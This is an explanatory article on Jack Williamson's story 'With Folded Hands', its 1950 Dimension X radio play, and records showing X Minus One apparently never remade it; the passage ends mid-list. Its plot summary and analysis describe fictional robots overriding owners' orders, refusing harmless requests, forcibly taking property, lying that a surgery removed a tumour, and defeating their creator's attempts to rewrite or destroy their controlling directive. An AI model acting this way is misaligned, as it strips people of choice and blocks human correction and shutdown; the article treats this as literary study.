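# Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" on NBC radio: the Dimension X play of 1950 and the question of an X Minus One version

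## What is "With Folded Hands" about, and what does its Prime Directive do?

"With Folded Hands" is a science-fiction novelette by the American writer Jack Williamson (1908–2006). In the story, small black robots called humanoids take over one inhabited planet after another by looking after people so thoroughly that nobody has anything left to do. John W. Campbell's monthly magazine Astounding Science Fiction published it in the July 1947 issue. On 15 April 1950, the American network NBC broadcast a half-hour radio play of the story in Dimension X, an anthology series with a new, self-contained story in each broadcast. NBC's later series X Minus One (1955–58) reused many Dimension X scripts, so it is easy to assume that it also produced "With Folded Hands".

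The plot follows from what the humanoids call the Prime Directive, a sentence every humanoid wears on its name plate: "To serve and obey, and guard men from harm."

### The story as printed

Underhill sells "mechanicals", the story's general word for household and working robots, in the small town of Two Rivers, on a planet that people settled long ago. His line, the androids, is a poor one. His own android needs slow, carefully pitched commands to set the table, then clears the dinner away before anyone has eaten it. Trade is bad and he owes money to the bank. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming new building on a vacant lot, with a humanoid in the window. Another humanoid glides up, greets him by name and offers a free trial in his home. No human salesman is involved. A single great brain, Humanoid Central, controls all the humanoids from a distant planet named Wing IV.

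That same evening Underhill's wife, Aurora, introduces a new lodger, Sledge, a sick and penniless old man who says he is a scientist. Sledge nearly dies of shock at the dinner table when Underhill mentions the humanoids. By the next day they are serving in the drugstore, directing traffic and cooking in Underhill's kitchen. The bank stops his credit, and his business collapses.

Sledge explains himself in a long confession at the centre of the story (the full text is in Silverberg's anthology *Men and Machines* (1968)). Sixty years earlier, on Wing IV, he discovered rhodomagnetics, an imaginary force associated with rhodium, ruthenium and palladium much as magnetism is with iron, cobalt and nickel. Other men discovered it too, and a war of less than a year wrecked the planet. Sledge built the humanoids to clear the ruins and prevent another war. He has been running from them for nearly fifty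 years.

In the rooms over the garage, the two men build a device meant to set off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV, 109 light-years away, and destroy Central. When Sledge fires it, Underhill watches the humanoids on a roof across the alley and waits for them to stop, but they keep working. One of them then breaks the lock, disconnects the device and explains that Central has a shield, copied from the equipment of a man who once tried to assassinate Sledge. The humanoids knew about the project from the start and let him finish it because they could use fusion power themselves.

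Sledge collapses and submits to the humanoids' care. When Underhill visits him in hospital the next day, the old man has a bandaged head and a cheerful, empty face. A humanoid says that surgeons have removed a tumour, which had given Sledge the delusion that he invented the humanoids and disliked the Prime Directive. Underhill knows this is a lie. On the drive home he insists, in terror, that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. The story ends with him in the passenger seat, with his hands folded on his knees and "nothing left to do".

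### How guarding comes to override obeying

The Prime Directive contains three orders, to serve, to obey and to guard, and its wording does not rank them. It also does not specify how much harm counts, how probable the harm must be, or whether a person may choose to risk it. These gaps don't matter for most of a servant's day, because the three orders call for the same actions. Williamson's story is largely a series of cases in which the orders conflict.

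In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) compares the Directive with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov was developing in stories of the same decade. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. His Second Law requires obedience except where an order would conflict with the First. Stoddard argues that the two codes rest on the same assumptions and that the humanoids' duty to protect overrides their obedience, which is only nominal. The comparison is a good one, though Williamson, unlike Asimov, leaves the reader to infer the ranking from what the machines do.

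At his office on the morning after the first meeting, Underhill tells a humanoid that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, since men no longer need to care for themselves. "Serve" has already lost its ordinary meaning of doing a job because someone wants it done. The humanoid treats its ability to do the job as a reason why nobody else should.

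The humanoids go further later that day. Underhill, dazed by his interview at the bank, drives through a stop light, and a humanoid pulls him over for endangering life. A human policeman would also have stopped him, but the humanoid adds that driving is too dangerous for human beings in any case, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that police will be unnecessary once every person is "completely supervised". It has gone from acting on a danger Underhill caused to acting on any danger that anyone might cause. Since almost everything people do carries some chance of injury, the humanoids could forbid almost anything on these grounds.

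The humanoid then tries to reassure him by saying that its kind cannot injure any human being "unless to prevent greater injury to another". Many human moral codes contain a similar exception. It is alarming here because Central estimates both injuries, decides which is greater and carries out the decision, and no one outside can correct its judgment.

The Directive mentions only harm, but the humanoids describe their purpose as the "happiness and safety" of mankind, and Sledge says he designed the system to secure both. If unhappiness is a kind of harm, the humanoids should also treat the unhappiness of a man who hates being guarded. On Wing IV they told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the Directive.

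### Three cases from the Underhill household

The humanoids rebuild Underhill's house around him, with sliding doors that only they can work. He asks for door knobs so that he can get into the bathroom without calling a servant. His humanoid answers that human beings have no need to open doors. Underhill's instruction is clear and harmless, and nobody has mentioned any danger, so the duty to "serve" is enough on its own to override the duty to "obey". The humanoids give safety reasons later, when he finds that he can't turn on the bathroom taps (someone might drown himself) or open a window (someone might fall or jump).

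The second case takes place in the basement, where Underhill goes to fetch tools for Sledge. When a humanoid catches him, he pretends to be interested in the new game room. The humanoid has already removed his son's darts and the old exercising clubs. Underhill bitterly suggests a set of wooden blocks. The humanoid tells him that wooden blocks are dangerously hard and might splinter, and sincerely offers to make soft plastic ones instead. The humanoids obey orders promptly and politely, but only when they don't consider the request risky. They restrict Aurora in the same way, taking away her kitchen, her needles and her car. They also take her novels because the characters are unhappy and in danger, and her sweets because the slightest excess weight shortens life.

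The humanoids don't forbid the daughter, Gay, anything. She has always wanted to be a great musician, and they give her expert violin lessons. She gives up the instrument anyway, telling her father that however hard she practises, she will never play as well as they do. Her case is the most troubling of the three. The damage comes from excellent service that she was free to ignore, so a better definition of "harm" would not fix it.

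### Why consent stops mattering

The humanoids formally ask Underhill to sign his property over in exchange for their service, and they advise him to consult his attorney. They also tell him that the document is "merely a legal formality" and that he has no choice. He refuses to sign, but this only delays the takeover. The bank, which humanoids now staff, petitions for his bankruptcy. The judges and lawyers have humanoid assistants, and the case takes a few days. A humanoid then arrives with a bulldozer.

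At home, his wife Aurora's consent does seem to count at first. When he orders the new humanoid out of the house, it refuses, saying that she has accepted the trial and only she can end it. Later he finds her in tears, asking whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids. The one beside him tells them both that its function is to serve all men, forever. No one can send it away any longer, even though it apparently needed permission to enter.

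After Sledge's attack fails, a humanoid tells Underhill that his part in the plot proves he lacks "discrimination of good and evil", and that he must therefore accept total service at once. By this reasoning, a serious objection to the humanoids is evidence that the objector is unfit to make one. Sledge himself sincerely approves of the humanoids once one has operated on him.

### Why Sledge locked the machines against human interference

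Sledge had respectable reasons for the Directive. His own discovery had just destroyed most of the life on his planet, and he no longer trusted people with powerful machines. Politicians and soldiers were pressing him for unrestricted mechanicals, which they meant to use to loot other worlds. A robot that obeyed its owner would have been one more weapon. So he made the commands permanent, moved all control into Central, and based Central's whole system of relays on the Directive, with defences against any human who tried to alter it.

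He meant those defences to stop bad men from misusing the machine, and had not considered that the Directive itself might be wrong. When he toured the planet and found people living as what he calls "pampered prisoners", he went to the tower to rewrite it. The humanoids overpowered him, put him on a ship and told him that he had become as dangerous as any other man. Williamson doesn't spell out their reasoning, but it follows from the exception about greater injury, because by the humanoids' measure someone who switches off the protection of every human being threatens more harm than any ordinary criminal could.

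Sledge had kept one safeguard for himself. The humanoids may not enter a place where he is, touch him or limit his freedom unless he asks. This immunity keeps them out of his rented rooms for most of the story. It failed him in the tower and fails again when he fires the device. The humanoid who disconnects the device explains that the immunity is subordinate to the Prime Directive.

What happens next shows that guarding does not always take priority. Sledge is on the floor, fighting for breath. Underhill orders the humanoid to fetch a doctor, but it stands still. It explains that the threat to the Directive is over, so Sledge's immunity applies again and it may neither help nor hinder him. It agrees only when Underhill asks for the doctor on his own behalf. The humanoids will therefore leave a man to die to respect a restriction that they ignored a few minutes earlier. The scene fits a ranking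 in which protecting the Directive itself comes first, followed by the immunity that Sledge wired in, the care of any particular human being, and finally everyday requests. Sledge, the only person with an immunity, whispers that he gives it up.

### Where Williamson said the story came from

The scholar Larry McCaffery interviewed Williamson in the mid-1980s, and *Science Fiction Studies* published the conversations in July 1991 as *An Interview with Jack Williamson*. Williamson says there that he wrote the story immediately after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt people's imaginations. It came from a feeling that inventions made "with the best intentions" might turn out disastrously in the long run. He took the specific idea from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion is unharmed by gravity, heat and radiation. It made him notice how inferior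 people are to machines in many respects, and he wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive.

McCaffery suggested that the story also reads like a child's rebellion against a protective mother. Williamson agreed, and described his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico. His mother feared scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, and kept him too long in a crib his father had built, until it became "a psychological prison". He felt overprotected by people he could not hate, because he loved them.

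The bomb explanation deserves more weight because the story supports it directly, with a hero who publishes some harmless-looking mathematics and sees it devastate a planet. The crib explanation is an interpretation that Williamson says he reached long afterwards. He had also spent two years in psychoanalysis before he wrote the story, which may have inclined him to look for causes in early childhood. Still, the crib explains why the humanoids are so gentle and why Underhill finds it so hard to fight them, which the bomb does not.

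Stoddard reads the story politically, with the humanoids as the socialist state and the assignment of property as its expropriation. The business plot partly supports this reading. Williamson took a broader view. He answered "Exactly" when McCaffery proposed that the humanoids stand for any protective arrangement that ends up constricting people, whether a seat belt, a family or a society.

### The sequel and its other ending

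Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell, who liked it and bought it. Campbell was enthusiastic about Joseph Rhine's studies of telepathy and similar powers at Duke University, and he suggested that Williamson look into them. This led to a serial, "...And Searching Mind", which ran in the magazine from March to May 1948. Risingshadow's *With Folded Hands... And Searching Mind*, a catalogue entry for a volume of Williamson's stories, notes that he rewrote the serial as the novel *The Humanoids*, which appeared in 1949.

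The novel is set on a new planet and has a new hero, a physicist named Clay Forester, who joins a band of rebels with psychic powers. In a question to Williamson, McCaffery describes the humanoids as defeated by those powers, and Williamson credits Campbell with the idea for the conclusion. In the published book, however, the rebels fail, the humanoids alter Forester's mind, and he wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist. Williamson told McCaffery that he had planned a tragedy seen through the eyes of people the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He judged the result ambiguous and unsatisfactory. He saw reviews from about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers interpreted the ending the same way. More than half a century later, Stoddard could not decide whether the book endorses the humanoids or is grimly ironic.

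The first story leaves no such doubt, because Underhill still knows what he has lost. It was also easy to find, having appeared in hardcover in Conklin's *A Treasury of Science Fiction* (1948) a year before the novel came out. A listener in April 1950 could have found two different endings to the humanoids' story in a bookshop.

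## How did Dimension X stage the humanoids in 1950?

The radio play kept the main outline of Williamson's story: bungling household robots, a superior brand from another planet, an inventor with a secret weapon and a bleak ending. Its credits are well documented, but little has been written about its staging. Cataloguers and fans have described the play in a few sentences each, and its script is not among the nine from Dimension X listed by Generic Radio Workshop, an online script library. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dimension X*, recordings of all fifty broadcasts survive, including this one.

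### A cheap series for adults

NBC ran Dimension X from 8 April 1950 to 29 September 1951, with a five-month break in the first half of 1951. It was one of the earliest American radio series to offer science fiction to adults, though 2000 Plus started shortly before it on the Mutual network. Most of the plays adapted published stories, many of them from *Astounding*. The first play came from *The Saturday Evening Post*, and the second, "With Folded Hands", was the first that NBC took from *Astounding*.

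The broadcast was a sustaining programme, meaning that NBC paid for it and it had no sponsor. Keeler (2019), in *Dear Editor*, a study based on NBC's papers, cites the first producer, Van Woodward, who recalled having about $2,000 a week. An average radio programme of the time cost $5,000 to $8,000 an episode. NBC saved money by using people it already had under contract.

The first thirteen plays, including this one, also went out live, so the actors, sound-effects crew and musicians had one chance to get the half-hour right.

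Dimension X was intended for adults, but children listened too. In June 1950 Stockton Helffrich, who managed the NBC department that vetted scripts, assured a worried listener that the series was for adults. Keeler found that on the same day he told Woodward that children listened to a programme broadcast at eight o'clock. "With Folded Hands" had also aired on a Saturday evening, nine weeks before the play that worried the listener.

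### The credits, and the missing cast list

The fullest credits are in the collector J. David Goldin's catalogue entry, which appears on the podcast page *Dimension X* from Boxcars711 Old Time Radio Pod. John Dunkel adapted the story, Edward King directed, Woodward produced, Norman Rose hosted and Bob Warren announced. The actors were Philip Bourneuf, Peter Capell, Bryna Raeburn and Alexander Scourby.

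Sources disagree about who wrote the script. Haendiges (2003), in the broadcast log *Dimension X*, credits "John Dossell of the NBC staff", while Goldin and other episode lists credit Dunkel. Dunkel is more likely to be right, since the other lists agree with Goldin and Haendiges makes mistakes elsewhere. Under 8 September 1950, for example, he lists a play as "First Contact", but his synopsis describes "The Outer Limit". "Dossell" could be a mishearing of a name read out at the end of the broadcast. The script is the only one for Dimension X credited to Dunkel; two staff writers, Ernest Kinoy and George Lefferts, adapted most of the others.

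None of the cast lists matches an actor to a part, and they disagree on the star. Haendiges names only Scourby, the log in Old Time Radio Researchers' *Dimension X* names Bourneuf and Scourby, and ElevenReader, describing a commercial release of the recordings, bills Capell and Bourneuf. The story has four essential voices, Underhill, Aurora, Sledge and the humanoids, so four actors would be enough. Raeburn, the only woman named, would be the obvious choice for Aurora, but she could equally have played a humanoid, or both parts, because the humanoids in the printed story have high voices.

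### From the shop to the operating table

Each Dimension X broadcast opened with the same routine. In the June 1950 script that survives as Generic Radio Workshop's *There Will Come Soft Rains / Zero Hour*, a narrator promises "Adventures in Time and Space ... told in future tense". Music builds to a cymbal crash, and the narrator says the series title with a heavy echo on the "X". He then asks the audience whether they can predict the future.

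"With Folded Hands" seems to have had a topical introduction of the same sort. A listener's summary in Awake at Midnight's *Dimension X* mentions a "great commercial" before the play that refers to the Mark III, a real computer built at Harvard for the US Navy. The programme had no sponsor, so this was more probably part of the host's opening than a true commercial. If so, the radio audience, unlike the magazine's readers, heard about a real machine before Williamson's imaginary ones.

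The play keeps the story's commercial setting. Haendiges describes robots that were "inefficient and bungling until a new brand appears on the market". In SciFiMike's episode guide, *Dimension X*, the main character is a manufacturer of domestic robots whose new competitor sells "humanoids". In the printed story, Underhill is only a dealer. Dunkel may have changed his job, or the guide may be imprecise. Either way, the humanoids threaten his living before they threaten his freedom, as in the magazine.

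The listener at Awake at Midnight remembers people who must sit with folded hands while robots feed them, and who face a lobotomy if they won't give up their free will. The broadcast therefore kept the brain surgery, which the network might have cut from a play that aired when children were listening. The summaries don't include the daughter's abandoned violin, the bathroom door or the soft plastic blocks. Dunkel had to cut a great deal, because the printed story would take well over an hour to read aloud and Boxcars711 Old Time Radio Pod gives the length of the whole recording as 29 minutes and 22 seconds, but the summaries are too short to show which household scenes he dropped.

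Sledge, the inventor who made the robots to serve mankind, is in the play, and so is his weapon. Awake at Midnight calls him "the professor" and asks whether he can finish the weapon before the robots locate him. That would be simpler suspense than Williamson's. In the magazine story, Sledge could never have succeeded, because the humanoids knew about the weapon all along. Dunkel may have kept that reversal for the end, in which case the listener was describing the story as it appears halfway through. It is also unclear whether Sledge tells his history in one long speech, as he does in print, or the play acts it out.

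Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, which introduces the recording, compares the play's bleak ending with the last page of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love the dictator who broke him. Orwell's novel was published ten months before the broadcast. The comparison rules out a rescue, but it would suit either of Williamson's closing scenes, in which Sledge is cheerful after his operation and Underhill insists in the car that he is happy. These accounts don't record which scene the radio audience heard last.

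### Was the Prime Directive spoken?

Readers of the magazine story learn the rule before any humanoid speaks, because it is written in glowing letters on the shop window. Radio listeners cannot see the window, so they can learn the rule only if someone in the play says it aloud.

Some version of the Directive must have been spoken, since SciFiMike describes the humanoids as devoted to both the "protection and service" of mankind. Tangent Online quotes it in full, but as the text of a sign, in the same form as the magazine, and takes its list of competing robots from the magazine as well. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of the actors' exact words. None of the summaries uses the phrase "Prime Directive". The play may well include it, but the summaries don't show that the phrase came from radio.

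### Giving a silent machine a voice

Williamson's humanoids are frightening partly because of how they look. In Astounding Science Fiction they are smaller and slimmer than a man, with shining black silicone skin and an oval face fixed in an expression of "alert and slightly surprised solicitude". The machine moves silently, and although its steel-coloured eyes are blind, it stops neatly in front of Underhill as if it could see him.

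That last detail is awkward for radio, because listeners can't tell that a silent character is present. A later Dimension X play solves this by leaving out a character's footsteps. In Generic Radio Workshop's *Dwellers In Silence*, a transcript of the broadcast of 19 July 1951, astronauts find an old doctor living with a family of androids on a deserted Earth. The doctor's slow, echoing footsteps are heard long before he speaks. His android wife says "Beautiful view" at the captain's elbow, over uneasy music, with no footsteps beforehand. The captain starts, and tells her that he didn't hear her come out.

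The words "At your service" could do a similar job for the humanoids. In the entry on the Boxcars711 Old Time Radio Pod page, Goldin puts the phrase in quotation marks and writes that the mechanicals are "always" at your service, so the play probably repeated it. In print, Underhill hears it in the showroom. A few minutes later, behind the building, he watches identical machines climb out of their crates, and one of them greets him by name in the same words. Williamson takes several sentences to show that the second machine is a perfect copy of the first and already knows what the first knows. On air, an actor could convey most of that by repeating the greeting in exactly the same tone.

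The largest gap in the record is what that tone was. The series voiced machines in two ways. Sometimes it distorted the voice, as in the June 1950 script, which calls for the clock in an automated house to have "a filtered, singsong voice, always in rhythm". At other times it left the voice unaltered. The androids in "Dwellers in Silence" sound human, and the only filtered voice is the doctor's own, on a telephone recording. An awkward pause gives his wife away when the captain compliments her on her youth. Lefferts adapted both plays, so they show what NBC's studio could do but not what Dunkel and King chose.

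The music is nearly as uncertain. Keeler reports that *Variety*'s reviewer called it "properly eerie" in the first broadcast. Goldin names no musician for "With Folded Hands", but his RadioGOLDINdex entry for *To The Future*, the play of 27 May 1950, credits Albert Buhrman with the music and Don Abbott as engineer. It lists the same producer, director, host and announcer as "With Folded Hands", so Buhrman and Abbott are the most likely people to have worked on the April play too.

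### Is a polite voice more frightening?

In Williamson's story, the humanoid's voice is pleasant, "high" and "melodious" when Underhill first hears it, and later soft, silvery and sweet. He is unsettled more by the machine's blind eyes and the "appalling" grace with which it fetches him a booklet, and he is startled that it knows his name. Only the last of these is easy to convey in dialogue. In the first scene, a courteous voice alone is therefore probably less threatening than the written version, because it sounds like a good shop assistant and the listener can't see the eyes.

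The advantage shifts to radio once the humanoids begin to refuse things. A reader can't forget that the speaker is a black machine with a fixed face, but a listener has only the voice. If it stays as warm for "you may not" as it was for "at your service", the listener hears no warning change of tone and no anger to resist. A mechanical filter would weaken this effect by making the speaker sound sinister from the first word. A plain voice would have suited this story better, though it would also have made the opening scene tamer.

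Keeler discusses listeners' protests about three Dimension X plays, none of them "With Folded Hands". The earliest letter in NBC's file is from a listener who wrote that she was "horrified" by "Zero Hour", in which children help invaders from another dimension kill their parents. The file contains no complaint about the lobotomies that robots perform in "With Folded Hands", but so few letters survive that this may be chance.

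## Did X Minus One repeat the play in 1955, and where else was it heard?

As far as the records show, X Minus One never broadcast "With Folded Hands", in 1955 or any other year. Old Time Radio Researchers' *X Minus One*, a log that Frank Passage maintained, lists 125 numbered broadcasts from 24 April 1955 to 9 January 1958, none of them based on a Williamson story. A university radio station in Michigan produced the script again in 1974. The 1950 recording circulated first among collectors of old-time radio (their name for American network drama up to about 1962) and later online.

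### Checking the log

Passage worked from the catalogues of clubs and dealers who traded in recordings, and he checked his data against a reference book by the radio historian Jay Hickerson. He found little disagreement about the dates and titles of X Minus One. But a catalogue from the North American Radio Archives included two undated plays that matched nothing elsewhere. Passage thought "The Atomic Lab's Problem" was most likely "Chain of Command", a comedy about intelligent mice in a government laboratory. He could not identify the other, "Night Camp", but its title does not suggest Williamson's story.

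J. David Goldin's catalogue, RadioGOLDINdex, provides a second check, because Goldin noted where else a script had been used. His entry for the Dimension X play "To the Future" gives the date of the X Minus One version, 14 December 1955. His entry for "The Outer Limit" lists five series that used the story besides the two from NBC. His entry for "With Folded Hands", which Boxcars711 Old Time Radio Pod reproduces, lists only one later use, on the series Future Tense on 28 May 1974. Goldin could have missed an NBC remake, but that is unlikely given how many lesser productions he found.

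OTR Plot Spot's *X Minus One*, a plot index based on its compiler's own log, also suggests that X Minus One did not repeat the play. Its cross-references list both NBC series for plays that both broadcast, such as "Child's Play" and "Marionettes, Inc.," but only Dimension X for "With Folded Hands."

### Why a 1955 version is easy to assume

X Minus One began as a revival of Dimension X, and it reused far more of the older series than most descriptions suggest. The Dimension X log from Old Time Radio Researchers lists 50 broadcasts, five of them repeats, which leaves 45 different programmes. X Minus One reused 32 of these. Thirty, or two-thirds of the 45, came back before the end of 1955.

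A reused play was usually a new performance of the old script. A reviewer at OTR Plot Spot who compared versions of "Knock" found that both NBC productions used the same script with different casts. "Time and Time Again" was also repeated nearly word for word, but ran a minute and a half shorter to make room for advertising.

It is usually said that only the first 15 episodes of *X Minus One* came from *Dimension X*. Old Time Radio Researchers repeats this in the description of its *X Minus One* recordings, although the group's own log shows otherwise. The number probably comes from counting an audition programme, dated 22 April 1955, as the first episode, which makes 15 remakes in a row before "The Cold Equations", a new play, on 25 August. But the remakes resumed a week later and continued for another 18 broadcasts, until 11 January 1956, so "The Cold Equations" was the only new play in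 the first 33 numbered broadcasts.

This matters for "With Folded Hands". If NBC had reused only 15 scripts, most of Dimension X would have been left out and one more missing play would be unremarkable. With 32 reused, Williamson's play belongs to a minority of 13. The other twelve are:

- "Report on the Barnhouse Effect"
- "The Lost Race" (Passage calls it "The Lost")
- "Destination Moon"
- "Beyond Infinity"
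- "The Potters of Firsk"
- "The Martian Chronicles"
- "The Professor Was a Thief"
- "Competition"
- "The Last Objective"
- "Pebble in the Sky"
- "Untitled Story"
- "Kaleidoscope"

Neither log includes a reason for any of the omissions. The list has work by Ray Bradbury, Isaac Asimov and Kurt Vonnegut, so an author's reputation did not guarantee a second production.

X Minus One did remake several other Dimension X plays about machines, which adds to the confusion. In "Almost Human", broadcast on 11 August 1955, a criminal steals an intelligent robot. In "A Logic Named Joe", on 28 December, home computers answer any question, including some that people should not ask. In "Marionettes, Inc.", on 21 December, a man buys a mechanical double to keep his wife company while he goes out. RadioGOLDINdex's *Marionettes Inc* calls the double a "humanoid" with "some ideas of his own". Someone who half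 remembers a 1955 X Minus One play about a humanoid may well be thinking of "Marionettes, Inc."

In the autumn of 1955, NBC was making X Minus One in cooperation with Street & Smith, the publisher of *Astounding*, the magazine that first printed Williamson's story. "With Folded Hands" would have suited that arrangement. By the end of February 1956, the show's partner was a rival magazine, *Galaxy*, which supplied many of the later stories.

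### Wrong labels and a similar robot

The mistake may also have come from "The Iron Chancellor", a play based on a Robert Silverberg story. A family buys a robot to make its life safer and healthier, and the robot pursues the task fanatically. It resembles Williamson's humanoids closely enough that OTR Plot Spot refers readers to "With Folded Hands". The play was an attempt to revive X Minus One in January 1973, fifteen years after the original series ended, but many logs list it with the original episodes.

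*X Minus One*, a list of errors in the recordings that collectors exchange, notes that "The Iron Chancellor" circulates as a broadcast of 27 January 1958, but there was no such broadcast. A collector with that file would seem to have an original X Minus One play about an overprotective household robot.

The same list includes two plays from other series that have circulated under the X Minus One name. One is "Convict", an episode of the Mutual network's Exploring Tomorrow with the opening and closing of X Minus One added. The other is "Competition", a Dimension X play from November 1950 and, like "With Folded Hands", one of the 13 that NBC did not remake. A recording of Williamson's play labeled X Minus One would therefore be weak evidence of a 1955 production. The credits would be better evidence, since Norman Rose hosted Dimension X and Fred Collins was the usual announcer of X Minus One.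 The theme music could also mislead, because the 1974 production borrowed it.

### The Kalamazoo production of 1974

*Future Tense* was a series from WMUK, Western Michigan University's radio station in Kalamazoo. Eli Segal, a professor at the university, produced and directed it. ITTDB's *Future Tense*, an entry in a database of time-travel fiction, credits the plays to Segal and his students. According to Passage's log, Old Time Radio Researchers' *Future Tense*, the series used local actors and a non-professional production staff.

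The first series ran Mondays to Thursdays through most of May 1974, and "With Folded Hands" was the fourteenth of its 16 broadcasts, on Tuesday 28 May. Segal took most of his scripts from X Minus One. Passage marks each play with the number of its earlier NBC broadcast or broadcasts, and "With Folded Hands" is the only one with only a Dimension X number, as one would expect if there was no X Minus One version to borrow.

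Segal updated the old scripts where necessary, moving the action to the 1970s and the Kalamazoo area. Passage does not record what he changed in Williamson's play, which in print takes place on a distant planet. The series used the original X Minus One music at the opening and close and between scenes, but usually left out the rocket launch. A listener who heard the 1974 "With Folded Hands" without its credits could easily mistake it for a lost X Minus One episode.

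The cast of the play is uncertain, but Goldin names some of the company. RadioGOLDINdex's entry for *The Defenders*, broadcast on 14 May, lists Mark Spink, John Provancher, Peg Small, Tom Small and John Scott. Spink, Peg Small and Scott appear again in its entry for *Really Heavy* and *Third From The Sun*, the double bill of 29 May, along with Roy Beck, Buck Evans and Richard Niessink. "With Folded Hands" was broadcast the day before, so some of these people probably acted in it, though nothing links any of them to a part.

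A recording of the production existed at least until the early 2000s. Passage based his log, last updated in May 2004, partly on listening to all 16 broadcasts of the first series, which he found "well done" for amateur work. Goldin lists the play separately as number 13269. He rates the sound of both "The Defenders" and the double bill as excellent, but collectors' copies vary. The reviewer who compared versions of "Knock", which WMUK broadcast the day before Williamson's play, called the Future Tense copy garbled but tolerable. Other plays from the series still circulate, including "The Seventh Victim", which Podbean's *Episode 9487* offers as a podcast.

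WMUK may have broadcast "With Folded Hands" more than once because, according to Passage, it appears to have repeated the first series in June 1974 and again in August 1976. The series was also recognized outside Kalamazoo. Its version of "A Pail of Air" won an Ohio State Award in 1975 for "network quality radio drama".

### What happened to the 1950 recording

NBC seems to have made little further use of its own production. Dimension X repeated five programmes during its run, but "With Folded Hands" was not among them. In June 1974, a few weeks after the Kalamazoo version, NBC's weekend programme Monitor rebroadcast the Dimension X recording of "Marionettes, Inc.", but Goldin lists no similar rebroadcast of Williamson's play.

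Collectors kept the play available instead. Passage's Dimension X log lists twelve clubs and dealers as references, including the Radio Historical Association of Colorado and a New Jersey man who traded as The Sci-Fi Guy. One of the dealers, Jerry Haendiges, published a log that was also a sales catalogue. The June 2003 version lists "With Folded Hands" as number 86762B. The first Dimension X play, "The Outer Limit", is 86762A, so the two were probably on opposite sides of one cassette.

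Free copies soon became much easier to find. On 28 November 2006 Old Time Radio Researchers, a volunteer group, uploaded its Dimension X collection to the Internet Archive. The page, *Dimension X - Single Episodes*, had received more than a million views by May 2026, although that figure covers the whole series. Its subject tags include "X Minus One" and "X Minus 1", so a search for that series can return Dimension X recordings.

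WRVO, a public radio station in upstate New York, also airs both series in the same science-fiction slot. One programme paired "Destination Moon" from Dimension X with "Double Dare" from X Minus One. The station's listings also include "The Roads Must Roll" and "Dwellers in Silence", but they are not evidence that it has broadcast "With Folded Hands".

The play is also on sale. The British bookseller Blackwell's lists it in a Dimension X collection. In mid-2026 Audible was selling it in Britain as a single download for 99 pence, and the listing gave the correct broadcast date. Audible's American page lists it at $1.43 and 28 minutes long. The American page also credits a companion download, "The Lost Race", to Radio Spirits, a company that reissues old programmes, which suggests that Radio Spirits supplied "With Folded Hands" too.

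Listeners can hear the recording for free on the science-fiction review site Tangent Online and on several podcasts that have reissued it. Tangent Online's copy lasts 29 minutes and 25 seconds, three seconds longer than the one from Boxcars711, which is a normal difference when people trim the same recording in different places. Chartable's *Dimension X Ep. #94* lists a podcast that pairs the play with "Knock" and dates it correctly.

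A less careful reissue, a podcast from Old Time Retro Radio that is also on Audible, lists the play as "episode 0" with the broadcast date "unknown". It credits Old Time Radio Researchers as its source and describes the recordings as a "Certified Public Domain Collection". However, that group's certification covered correct labelling and, at the highest level, completeness, but not copyright. Passage's log includes a warning that the programmes may still be under copyright.

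## Did radio spread the idea?

NBC broadcast "With Folded Hands" nationally less than three years after the story appeared in a magazine. The evidence that a great many people heard the play is indirect. The case that radio made stories about dangerous machines familiar is fairly good, though it rests on radio in general more than on this play. The play itself may have shaped how people later thought about machines built to protect them, but most of the story's traceable later influence came through print.

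### How large was the audience?

Keeler's study of Dimension X contains no ratings, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how many homes a rating point represented. It reports that in 1950, 94.7% of American households had at least one radio, while about 9%, or 3.875 million, had a television. That implies about 43 million households, almost 41 million of them with a radio. A rating point represented roughly 1% of radio homes, which would have been about 400,000 homes.

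Even with a very low rating, the play probably reached more people than the story had in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding*, a specialist monthly. But the magazine's buyers had chosen to read science fiction, while some people with the radio on at eight o'clock on a Saturday may not have been paying much attention.

The rating was probably not high. Network radio was losing ground, and World Radio History contrasts the 1949–50 season with the season two years earlier, when 15 programmes averaged a rating of 20 or better. CBS had also taken some of NBC's biggest stars. Dimension X was in its second week, with no sponsor and no star of that kind to attract listeners.

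The trade press offers little evidence on whether radio spread the idea. Herb Gilb reviewed the series for *Variety* on 12 April, three days before "With Folded Hands", so he was writing about the first play. He predicted "wide listenership", but only "from those interested in probing the unknown". The breakfast cereal Wheaties sponsored the series for two months from July 1950, so at least one advertiser thought the audience worth paying for. In August 1951 an article about an NBC sales plan in the trade weekly *Broadcasting Telecasting* gave the series' gross cost as $2,941 a week. That was cheap, but the series ended the following month.

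Listeners' letters don't settle the matter either, because few people wrote about any of the plays. In November 1950 Helffrich, NBC's head of script vetting, told a colleague that the woman who handled audience mail had received nothing for or against "Hello Tomorrow" or "No Contact", which NBC had already performed twice.

Online figures are larger, but the Internet Archive page with more than a million views holds the whole series. Dividing the total equally among fifty broadcasts would give each about 20,000 views, but an equal split is improbable, because famous authors attract more listeners and some people start at the beginning and give up. A page view also doesn't mean that someone heard a whole play, and one person can visit many times. The count shows that Dimension X has a following among people who look for old radio today, but it doesn't show how many heard Williamson's play,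 and it isn't evidence about 1950.

### Machines on the air in 1950

The case that radio made dangerous machines familiar is stronger, because "With Folded Hands" was one of many radio plays about them. "Everybody wants to do a show with a science-fiction format," *Variety* wrote in March 1950, in an article quoted by Keeler. Mutual had just launched 2000 Plus, which used new scripts instead of published stories. Its seventh play, on 26 April, was "When the Machines Went Wild". Surviving recordings lack the first few minutes, but the title suggests machines in open revolt. "The Brooklyn Brain" followed in June, and "The Doom Machine" and "The Robot Killer" in August.

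Dimension X had several machine plays of its own that spring and summer, and the machines go wrong in different ways:

- In "Almost Human", from a story by Robert Bloch, the thief teaches the stolen robot his trade, so the fault lies with the teacher.
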